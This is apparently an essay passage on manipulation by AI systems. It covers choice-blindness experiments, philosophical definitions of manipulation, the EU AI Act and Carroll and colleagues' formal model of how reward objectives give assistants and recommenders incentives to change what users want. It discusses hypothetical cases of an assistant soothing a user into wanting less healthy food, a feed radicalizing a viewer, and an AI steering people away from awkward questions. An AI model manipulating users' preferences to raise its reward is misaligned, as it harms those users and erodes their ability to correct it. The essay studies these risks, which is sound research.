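Beth is imaginary, but psychologists have tried something milder on real people. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes then showed people the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People often failed to notice and readily explained why they preferred it, an effect known as *choice blindness*. Hall and colleagues later reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and people accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether any new attitudes would last.

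*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on whether secretly altering people's answers to political questions changes their attitudes. In the first, 140 participants recruited on a Swedish university campus rated twelve political statements from 0 to 100, including a proposal to return schools from local to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, after software had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to state the position shown, while the rest also had to explain it. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

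Participants accepted 52 percent of the reversed answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. The table gives the percentage of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer.

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
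| Reversed and accepted | 73 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| Reversed but corrected | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Never reversed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

Strandberg and colleagues estimate from both experiments combined that, a week later, attitudes on the accepted answers had still shifted by about 10 points if participants had only stated the position, and about 20 points if they had explained it. These are large effects for one short conversation in which nobody argued for anything.

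But which answers counted as accepted depended on the participants, who tended to accept reversals of views they had held less confidently, and such views may be easier to move. The software chose at random which answers to reverse, so the fairer comparison is between all the reversed answers, including the corrected ones, and the answers left alone. On that comparison, views still shifted after a week, but much less, by about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

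The effect of explaining is also less certain than it looks. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the reversals, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually open to the new position. Across all reversed answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift measured minutes later, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in either experiment.

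It is also unclear how far the results generalise. The participants were mostly young adults at one university, and the statements concerned education and the environment. Taya and colleagues (2014) found a change in preferences for faces that had disappeared a week later. But Sharot and colleagues (2012) misled people about which holiday destinations they had chosen and found an effect on their ratings two to three years later. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* also reports lasting attitude changes in a series of choice blindness studies conducted close to real elections.

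Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were irrational. People partly work out their own opinions from what they believe they have said, much as they work out a friend's opinions from what the friend says. Someone who sees her own answer on a screen has some reason to think it is her view.

These experiments show that people can sincerely endorse an opinion, and give reasons for it, even if they would be surprised to learn how they came to hold it. They don't test Alice's later verdict, because she approves after learning exactly what the assistant did, while the participants had a false belief about their own earlier answers. The researchers eventually told them the truth but didn't report whether anyone wanted to keep the new opinion, and perhaps most would have dropped it.

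Asking people to defend a preference may not reveal whether it was planted, which is a problem for using endorsement as a test. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found no semantic or emotional differences between people's explanations of their real choices and of choices they had been misled into thinking they made. If explaining a planted view does strengthen it, asking people to defend it could even make the problem worse.

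Historical tests have a related problem if we rely on people to report their own histories. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2018) takes recent psychological research to show that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour. Beth would wrongly explain why she loves philosophy, and we could correct her only if we knew about the dean.

Endorsement is still some evidence that an answer wasn't planted. Suppose half of someone's answers are planted, as with the four that each participant reviewed, and she accepts all of her real answers and half of the planted ones. If she accepts an answer, the chance that it was planted falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If she rejects it, it was certainly planted. A complaint is therefore much stronger evidence of manipulation than approval is evidence against it.

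## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence?

If a person's approval is weak evidence that nobody manipulated her, we need another way to tell, and the obvious one is to look at what the influencer did.

Here are four attempts to change how Alice eats. Her doctor tells her, truthfully, that her blood pressure is dangerous, which frightens her into giving up burgers. A friend who wants company at a burger bar tells her that she looks wonderful and that her cholesterol is fine. Both are true, but he leaves out her blood pressure. A cookery teacher is so funny, and so obviously loves vegetables, that after a year Alice loves them too. A delivery app detects that she orders more when she is lonely, so on evenings she spends alone it sends her pictures of friends sharing a meal, without telling her why.

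Most people would say that the friend and the app manipulate her and that the doctor and the teacher don't. But all four influence her partly through her feelings, and only the friend misleads her about her health.

### Getting round her reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, "bypass" applies to hypnosis and subliminal messages as people popularly imagine them, and to hardly anything in ordinary life. Even the app wouldn't count, since Alice still looks at the menu, thinks about the money and decides. If we count every non-rational influence instead, the doctor would count as manipulating Alice, because fright moved her as well as the facts, and so would anyone who dresses up for an interview count as manipulating the interviewer.

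We could reply that feeling a fitting emotion is part of reasoning well. On that view the doctor isn't manipulating, because fear is a fitting response to danger. But then we have to know which emotions are fitting, and that is most of what we wanted to learn from the definition.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The manipulator interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes the friend well, because he relies on Alice to draw a sensible conclusion from what he has told her. The view's implications for the soothing are less clear. If Alice's reasons depend on what she cares about, the assistant changed her reasons when it changed what she cares about, and she responds properly to the new ones.

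### Three levers

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures three levers inside a person, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to the ones that bear on it. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already is.

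This covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about layoffs at work. Her partner Jack reminds her of them while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jack may say nothing false, and Jill may be right to worry about her job, but her job has nothing to do with the holidays. The app uses Alice's loneliness in much the same way. The doctor and the teacher pass Noggle's test if the risk is as serious as the doctor suggests and vegetables are as good as the teacher says.

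The soothing is a harder case for Noggle's account. He holds that fear is appropriate for someone who wants something and believes she is unlikely to get it. While Alice still wants to be healthy, calming her removes an appropriate emotion, so the assistant's first steps are manipulative. But suppose it continues until she no longer much wants to be healthy or thinks she has much reason to be. Her calm now suits her desires, and her desire for a burger matches her beliefs about what she has reason to do, so every lever seems to be back at its ideal setting. We can still criticise how the assistant got her there, but if it had changed everything at once, as Tom's pill does, there would be no faulty stage to criticise, unless some things are worth wanting whatever a person thinks of them.

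Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. On Noggle's 1996 view, manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting state as faulty, while others say the state must actually be faulty. A preacher who sincerely believes in hell and terrifies a child with it isn't manipulating her on the first view, but on the second he is if there is no hell. The first view is also hard to apply to AI systems, because it is unclear whether an assistant regards anything as faulty.

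Open pressure is another problem, because a teenager can nag his parents into buying him a phone without giving them any false beliefs. Noggle's more recent *Mistake Account* therefore adds *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The parents give in while still thinking that the phone is a bad idea. This probably describes many parents, but some will correctly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to say what mistake they made.

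### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

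Uber provides a real example of influence that may be manipulative. When drivers tried to stop work, its app might tell them that they were $10 away from making $330. Drivers could see the message, and it may have been accurate. But the $330 target was arbitrary, and a driver might not have realised how strongly a nearby target can motivate people to keep working.

Researchers still use definitions of this kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. It also tests whether manipulation affects users' beliefs less when the interface discloses it.

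Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A man whose mother sighs down the phone until he agrees to visit may know exactly what she is doing. Some hidden influences also aren't manipulative. A patient may not notice what a nurse is doing to him during an operation, but she isn't manipulating him.

Klenk also explains why the hidden-influence view is attractive. If a person sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden separates it from both, so anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to do so.

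Suppose Alice's assistant told her every morning that it was going to make her care less about her health, and explained how. That would be an improvement, because she could switch it off. But if she had grown too fond of it to switch it off, and the soothing still worked, the original Alice would have much the same complaint.

### Careless influence

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In a 2022 version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as he wishes. The mother on the phone may not care whether her son has neglected her, as long as he comes. The proposal also separates good teachers from bad ones. Two cookery teachers could tell the same jokes, but one might not care whether the jokes reveal any reasons to his students, and would be just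 as willing to use them to sell lard.

The proposal suits software particularly well because we can apply it without deciding whether the software has intentions. For example, an app that sends whichever message produces the most orders does so regardless of whether the message gives anyone a reason to order.

Klenk's account works less well when someone is careless with the truth but happens to tell it. Suppose a bored doctor reads Alice the warning about her blood pressure only because the clinic pays her to, and doesn't care whether it gives Alice a reason to change. The account seems to imply that the doctor is manipulating Alice with a fact that Alice badly needs, but most of us would just call her a bad doctor.

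The table applies the four ideas to the cases so far.

| | Non-rational means? | Lever moved from its ideal? | Hidden? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's warning | Partly | No | No | No |
| Friend's half-truth | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher's enthusiasm | Partly | No | No | No |
| App's pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teenager's nagging | Yes | If it causes akrasia | No | Usually |
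| Assistant's soothing | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes |

No column gives the intuitive answer in every row without some stretching. Shlomo Cohen concludes that "manipulation" has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. An influence can exploit someone's weaknesses, lack transparency or have effects she doesn't want, and the more of these features it has, the more clearly it is manipulation. In 2025 work on nudges, artificial intelligence and deepfakes, Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. This seems sensible for a law, which can leave unclear cases alone, but may be less so for an AI system that learns to find them.

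### Is it always wrong, and does it have to do harm?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the person. The friend at the burger bar is counting on Alice to decide for herself. Her second reason is that autonomous people wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting hide their worst habits and time their compliments, and few of us would want them to stop.

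One reply to the first point is that someone with false beliefs may make her own choice and still be less able to get what she wants. The second point seems right, but it shows only that a reasonable person can welcome some manipulation. It doesn't count against Alice, a reasonable person who heard about one particular instance and turned it down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has probably done her good, and he has supported her own choice. Still, it would have been better if he could have helped her without manipulation, which suggests that manipulation can be objectionable even when it harms nobody. Few philosophers, if any, argue that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

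Alice's assistant could have acted more like Tonya's friend and played on Alice's fears whenever she wavered about her diet. She might have disliked this, but many people would find it easier to forgive than the soothing, because it served the goal she had asked for help with. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which helps to explain the difference. Alice set the terms when she asked for help with eating better, and the assistant broke them by soothing her. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. On her view, we would need to say which right the assistant infringed, and one plausible candidate is Alice's right to have it keep to what she had asked for. Someone soothed by an assistant that had agreed to nothing would have a weaker complaint.

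### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

It is hard to check whether a chatbot is careless about reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews what researchers might try to measure instead. It characterises AI manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and focuses on systems whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If one arrow runs from the assistant's actions to Alice's worries, and another from her worries to its reward, the assistant has an incentive to change her worries. It may never act on this incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to discover that soothing her increases its reward.

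Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Under the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One possible test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If soothing Alice stopped raising her satisfaction score and the assistant switched to flattery, that would suggest it had been soothing her to raise the score. But tests of intent often need access to a system's model of the world, which can be very hard to extract.

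Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask her whether she is aware of it, but she may misunderstand the system, or say yes because the question suggests it. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. This seems too neat, because the man with the sighing mother knew what she was doing and wasn't happy about it, but she hardly coerced him. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires.

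Harm is the hardest to measure. We might compare a person with how she was before, but people change anyway, and often for the better. We might instead compare her with how she would have been without the system, but somebody has to decide what "without the system" means and whether the difference is bad.

Alice's assistant had the incentive, it probably had the intent in this thin sense, and she didn't know what it was doing. We can establish all of that without asking the earlier or the later Alice what she thinks. Their disagreement matters only when we ask whether she was harmed.

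But incentives and intent are also present in influence that nobody objects to. Software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and must act on that incentive to be useful. Students can also consent to this. Carroll and colleagues therefore find it promising to ask people about their meta-preferences. Facebook could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender system take account of the answers. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Alice's case shows why asking beforehand matters more.

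*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation, for Google DeepMind's tests, as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. Manipulation always involves *process harm*, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. It involves *outcome harm* only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for them. Alice has therefore suffered process harm, however pleased she is. It is a little surprising that someone who saw through the attempt and ignored it has suffered process harm too.

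Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The second measure counts a change the same way whether the model tricked the person or convinced them with a good argument, so they call it "persuasive efficacy". The first measure is closer to Alice's complaint, but it would include what her assistant did only if calming people down, which is usually kind, were on the list of manipulative tactics.

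Several AI developers now refer to manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish about their models. A rule against lying would be simpler to write, but it wouldn't cover the friend at the burger bar, who told no lies, or the assistant, which could have acted as it did without lying.

### The European Union's test of significant harm

Akbulut and colleagues contrast their approach with the European Union's AI Act. As they describe it, Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", so process harm alone isn't enough for a practice to be prohibited.

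Under such a rule, Alice's contentment neither excuses the assistant nor counts against it. Her case would depend largely on how the soothing affects her health. If it makes a heart attack much more likely, it is hard to see how her approval could make that harmless.

Now suppose a companion app poses no risk to a woman's health. It gradually replaces her love for her friends with love for the app, and leaves her solvent and delighted. As with Tom's pill, whether this harms her depends on which theory of welfare is right, so a court that applied the condition would have to take a side. The case might also never reach court, because the woman has the most to complain about but doesn't object.

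Requiring significant harm makes sense, because a ban without that condition might cover much ordinary advertising. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. An assistant that made ten million people slightly less careful about salt might do no significant harm to any one of them and still cause many deaths.

A law that requires a human manipulator could also miss Alice's assistant, since nobody at the company decided to soothe her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which came out before the Act was final, discusses prohibited techniques that are used "purposefully". It proposes interpreting that word using the thin notion of intent, which separates a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident. On that reading, a system could use a technique purposefully even if its designers hadn't planned it.

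### Does the distinction rest on a mistake about free will?

So far we have assumed that a real line separates manipulation from legitimate influence, even if nobody has drawn it exactly. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that resemble the human brain, doubts this. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that the concept of manipulation depends on a false picture of how people come to want things.

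When we watch a woman pick up her coffee, we can't predict exactly how her arm will move, but we can predict that she will drink it. We explain this by saying she wants the coffee. Byrnes thinks we intuitively picture such a want as having no cause of its own, and picture our own free will the same way. A full causal explanation of a choice then seems to take the choice away from us, and a partial one seems to take away part of it. Someone who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach made him want food may feel slightly like a puppet.

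Our idea of manipulation builds on this picture. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the event back through Ahmed to Bob's free will and stop there, as if nothing had caused Bob to want what he wanted. So we say that Bob was really responsible and that Ahmed was his instrument.

Byrnes adds that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if it seems good to us and "manipulation" if it seems bad. He says in a footnote that we should ideally judge this beforehand, because a brainwashed person will be very happy, looking back, to have been brainwashed. This is also the reason to ask Alice in advance. Byrnes takes it to be true by definition that brainwashed people are happy about it afterwards. That is too strong, since some surely come to resent it, but they are happy about it in the cases that matter here.

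According to Byrnes, the trouble is that everyone's wants have causes. Ahmed's deepest desires come from his biology, upbringing and circumstances, whether or not Bob is around. However far back we trace those causes, we never reach a free will that belongs only to Ahmed.

Byrnes then looks for a replacement that doesn't depend on the false picture, and finds problems with each candidate. One is to call someone an agent if we can predict what she will achieve better than how she will achieve it. But a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if she pursued them cleverly enough. Another is to require an AI to give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this more appealing, but he wants an advanced AI to explain difficult truths to people, and he doesn't think it could do this well without caring whether they understood.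 Since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that cared about what people understood would also be aiming, in part, at what they end up wanting. A third is to have the AI learn which kinds of influence people consider good, but the AI could gradually change what they consider good.

A capable AI makes the problem worse. Byrnes expects such a system to end up with true beliefs and concepts that match how the world works. The better it can predict how a person will respond to what it might say, the less use it will have for the idea that some of her responses are freely her own. It will see her more as a programmer sees a piece of software, which does what its inputs make it do. A motive not to manipulate people would then depend on a concept the system had abandoned.

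People also know that wants have causes, and many of them are still reliably helpful. Byrnes considers whether an AI could be like them. He points out that the moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, and that this illusion does no harm to someone who plans lunar missions. That is because she calculates with physics and ignores how the moon looks. An AI that planned with an accurate model of people might ignore its intuitions about manipulation in the same way. People who become good at changing what others want usually carry on and call it inspiration or leadership. Similarly, an AI that wanted paperclips and also wanted to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms towards paperclips and describe this to itself as helpful counsel.

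The argument about free will seems weaker than the argument about capable AI. A genuine signature and a forged one both have complete physical explanations, and we can still tell them apart by which explanation is true. In the same way, we can distinguish the doctor's influence from the friend's without supposing that anyone's wants are uncaused. The doctor told Alice what she needed to know to get what she wanted, and the friend kept it from her. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argues that we can describe deception in terms of two parties' preferences and one party's false beliefs. Byrnes replies that particular examples needn't mention free will, and that he discussed it mainly to open readers to the possibility that no precise definition exists.

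That possibility is harder to dismiss for Alice, because the version of her case that matters involves no false belief. Even if we could distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, Byrnes would still have reason to worry about whether an AI would keep respecting the distinction.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a precise concept probably does exist. He suggests that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by overwriting the goal of another part. If the parts did this all the time, the system would be useless for anything complicated. So any general intelligence must somehow stop its parts from manipulating one another, and different systems may arrive at much the same solution. Wentworth concedes that this argument doesn't show what the solution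 is.

Byrnes answers with the example of a woman who wants to look nice tonight and so wants to dry her wet sweater in ten minutes. The only way to do it is on the hottest setting, which will shrink the sweater. She doesn't solve this problem by giving up her wish to look nice, and Byrnes thinks this is because no separate part of her is in charge of drying. She concentrates on the sweater for a moment while the larger aim stays at the back of her mind, as someone studying one corner of a painting stays aware of the rest. The lesson for AI is then just the obvious one, that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and avoid doing what would bother them.

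The reply was that people do lose sight of their larger aims when they get caught up in a smaller task, and pursue it long after it has stopped serving its purpose. Byrnes agrees, but says they usually notice later that they failed to get what they really wanted, and learn from it.

This may be true of sweaters, but it doesn't help much with Alice. A person can notice that she didn't get what she wanted only if she still wants it, and the soothing removed Alice's wish. The more an AI changes what its supervisor wants, the less it can learn from her objections about what counts as manipulation.

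Another commenter proposes distinguishing "legitimate" from "illegitimate" ways of changing one's mind. People generally trust their future opinions because they expect to know more by then, but they make exceptions, such as for opinions they will form while drunk. Many people refuse to try heroin, even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that as a legitimate way of coming to want something. Byrnes thinks "illegitimate" is a better word than "manipulation" for what an AI should avoid, but that it names a complicated mixture of human wishes without defining it.

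Some commenters think we can manage without a definition of manipulation. A person could tell an obedient AI not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to ask her about doubtful cases before it acts. This would have helped Alice, who had a clear opinion about being soothed and would have given it if asked. Another commenter objects that an AI with aims of its own might steer a person away from asking awkward questions, or choose only influences she wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time. Her answers protect her only if the AI has not already begun to manipulate her.

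## Why would an AI trained to satisfy people change what they want?

An AI can start manipulating people while pursuing only the aim its developers gave it. Alice's assistant aimed only to satisfy her, and soothing her was a good way to do that. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to work out when such manipulation happens, and found that it happens under several objectives a well-meaning developer might choose.

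### A model in which wants can change

The usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in (S), the actions the system can take (A), the probability that each action leads from one state to another (T), and a single reward function (R) that scores everything that happens.

A *Dynamic Reward MDP* (DR-MDP), written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person may be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of reaching a particular new world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change what happens to someone, what she thinks of it, or both.

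In the earlier example, Bob's AI system can show him a conspiracy video at each step, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, after which he has his natural preferences. The two versions of Bob give these actions the same scores as before.

| | Doing nothing | Showing him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

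The best policy according to natural Bob's scores is never to show him conspiracies, even if he has somehow become a conspiracy theorist, while the best according to influenced Bob's scores is always to show them. Bob's case is therefore what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could reach.

A reward function is reachable if, under some policy, the person has a chance of ending up with it. If the system weren't persuasive enough to change what Bob wants, and nothing else would change it, only his original reward function would be reachable, and there would be no ambiguity about which one to satisfy. So an increase in a system's persuasiveness alone can make it harder to give the system a good objective.

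Training requires a single number, U(ξ), for each possible history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. Once developers have chosen U, the problem is again an ordinary MDP, which Carroll and colleagues prove by including the entire history in the state. The DR-MDP is useful because it shows that developers had to choose U. The standard objective, Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), doesn't include the person's cognitive state θ, but the scores still come from someone in a particular cognitive state.

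### Which Bob keeps the score?

One option is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. This is the *real-time reward* objective:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

It is also how the sceptic wanted to score Alice's life, and it sounds humane, since the person living through each moment gets to judge it. Another option, *final reward*, scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end, after H steps:

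U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This has a rationale too, because people often understand an experience better once it is over.

Suppose Bob starts with his natural preferences and the system shows him conspiracies at all three steps. If each step is scored by his preferences at the time, the first scores −100, but his preferences have changed by the second, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If every step is scored by his final preferences, each scores 100 and the total is 300. Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 either way, because his preferences never change.

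| Steps | Conspiracies, real-time reward | Conspiracies, final reward | Nothing, either objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays from the third step onwards. Under final reward it pays even if there is only one step, because his original objection never enters the sum. (Scoring everything by his original preferences would give −300 for the three steps, so the system would leave him alone, though that objective has problems of its own.)

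No fixed score, however low, can protect Bob against a system that plans far enough into the future. If he had scored the first step −1,000, the system would need only 13 steps to come out ahead. He could try to make his objection grow with the number of steps, but Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in return, and the two would keep escalating without end.

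Someone who favors real-time reward might accept all this and say that, if the scores are right, Bob gets more of what he wants as a conspiracy theorist, just as Tom does after the pill. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumes we can add up scores over time and compare those of different selves, and philosophers dispute both. They also give an example that is harder to accept. We can adapt it to a woman who normally gives peace and quiet a 5 and interference from her AI system a 0. The interference makes her elated, and when elated she gives peace and quiet a 25 and interference a 20.

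Over three steps, peace and quiet earns 15. Interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, which is the best the system can do. She prefers peace and quiet by 5 points in either mood, but the system interferes anyway because she gives higher scores when she is elated. A hedonist may still think the elation is good for her, but it would be strange to defend the objective as respecting her preferences.

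### Influence compared with what?

To say that a system changed someone, we need some idea of how she would have turned out without it. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

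An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the person, meaning that she develops differently than she would have otherwise.

The term "influence incentive" is neutral, since it applies even to software that teaches mathematics well. It also covers accidental influence. If developers reward a system only for being unpredictable, and its random behaviour happens to change the people around it, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing people does nothing to raise the reward. Some earlier researchers would have called this a side effect. Carroll and colleagues include it because side effects on people aren't always harmless, which seems reasonable if the question is what will happen to Bob rather than who is to blame.

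But inaction isn't always easy to identify. An assistant can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. If a feed has shown people outrage for ten years and we take that as the baseline, more outrage doesn't count as influence, but a switch to gardening videos does.

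### Planning further ahead

A system's *planning horizon* is the number of steps over which it maximises its reward. Bob's case suggests that a longer horizon makes influence more attractive, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in Theorem 1.

It concerns a person with two possible cognitive states, an original one, θ₀, and an altered one, θ₁. Some action available to the system moves her from θ₀ to θ₁, and she can't go back. Every action has a certain result. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

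r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never alter her. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

If the system can get more reward per step from the altered person than it could ever get from the original one, altering her maximizes its total reward, provided enough steps remain afterwards. The proof relies on the fact that reward is lost only once, when she is changed, while the gain repeats at every later step.

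This can happen quickly. Suppose Alice rates an ordinary day 6 and a day after the soothing 9, but the soothing takes ten days and unsettles her, so she rates each of those days only 4. The assistant loses 2 points a day for ten days, or 20 in total, and then gains 3 points a day, so it is ahead within another week. If the soothing took a year, the assistant would need about eight more months to make up the loss.

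Real people are less predictable than the theorem assumes, and they do change back. Bob returns to his natural preferences whenever the system stops influencing him, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, though the same arithmetic does. If an influence wears off, the system has to keep renewing it, and any reward lost in doing so lowers the average. This removes the incentive only if that loss is large.

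The important condition is that the person could have an outlook that would lead her to give higher scores. This is probably true of nearly everyone. The exception would be someone who already had the most easily satisfied preferences the system could give her. Even Ben, who wants such preferences, doesn't have them yet.

None of this shows that a real system would find the influential policy. The theorem is about which policies are best, and training often produces a policy that is much worse than the best one.

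### Planning less far ahead

If long horizons are the problem, we could try short ones. A system that learns from two steps at a time can't discover a way of changing people that takes a hundred steps, and with a horizon of two steps it would leave Bob alone. Researchers call a system that considers only the next step *myopic*.

But a system with a short horizon can also overlook the bad effects of influencing people. Suppose a reader rates a solid news story 5 and a clickbait headline 8. The clickbait disappoints her, and she then trusts the site so little that she rates everything else it shows her 1. A system that considers only the next item will choose the clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over ten items, her ratings will total 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, while ten news stories would have totaled 50. These figures are invented, but Carroll and colleagues use an example with the same structure.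 They also report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A system that plans for all ten items does even better, with a total of 53, by showing nine news stories and then the clickbait. Because the clickbait comes last, it can't lower any later scores. If the system always plans as though several more items will follow, it keeps showing her news.

Developers can stop the clickbait by giving the system a longer horizon, but the system may then learn a worse form of influence. Getting a person addicted to a site takes time, and only a system that looks far enough ahead could learn that doing so increases its reward.

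There may also be no simple cut-off between the planning horizons at which influencing people is the best policy and those at which it isn't. Carroll and colleagues give figures for such a case, which we can illustrate with a story of our own. An assistant talks a man into a demanding hobby that he can't easily drop. The first two weeks score −10 each, while he buys equipment and hurts his back. The third week scores 9, the fourth 8, and so on, with scores eventually falling below zero as the novelty fades. Without the hobby, every week would score 1. Starting the hobby is the best policy if the assistant plans for between 6 and 15 weeks, but not if it plans for a shorter or longer period. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the best policy at every odd horizon but no even one.

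It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is looking. According to Carroll and colleagues, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that myopia may hide the value of influence from a system, but that some training methods can accidentally reveal it.

Video recommendations illustrate how this could happen. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch in the whole session. Although the system seemed to consider only the next choice, how long someone keeps watching depends partly on what it shows her later. Each time engineers retrain the system on recent data, its predictions reflect how it has recently been choosing videos, and it uses those predictions to choose the next ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same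 policy as planning the whole session from the start. The system then effectively plans over the whole period that its measure of success covers. Some recommenders may not get this far, because real predictions are often poor, audiences change, and platforms filter and reorder the results.

### Which systems have objectives like these?

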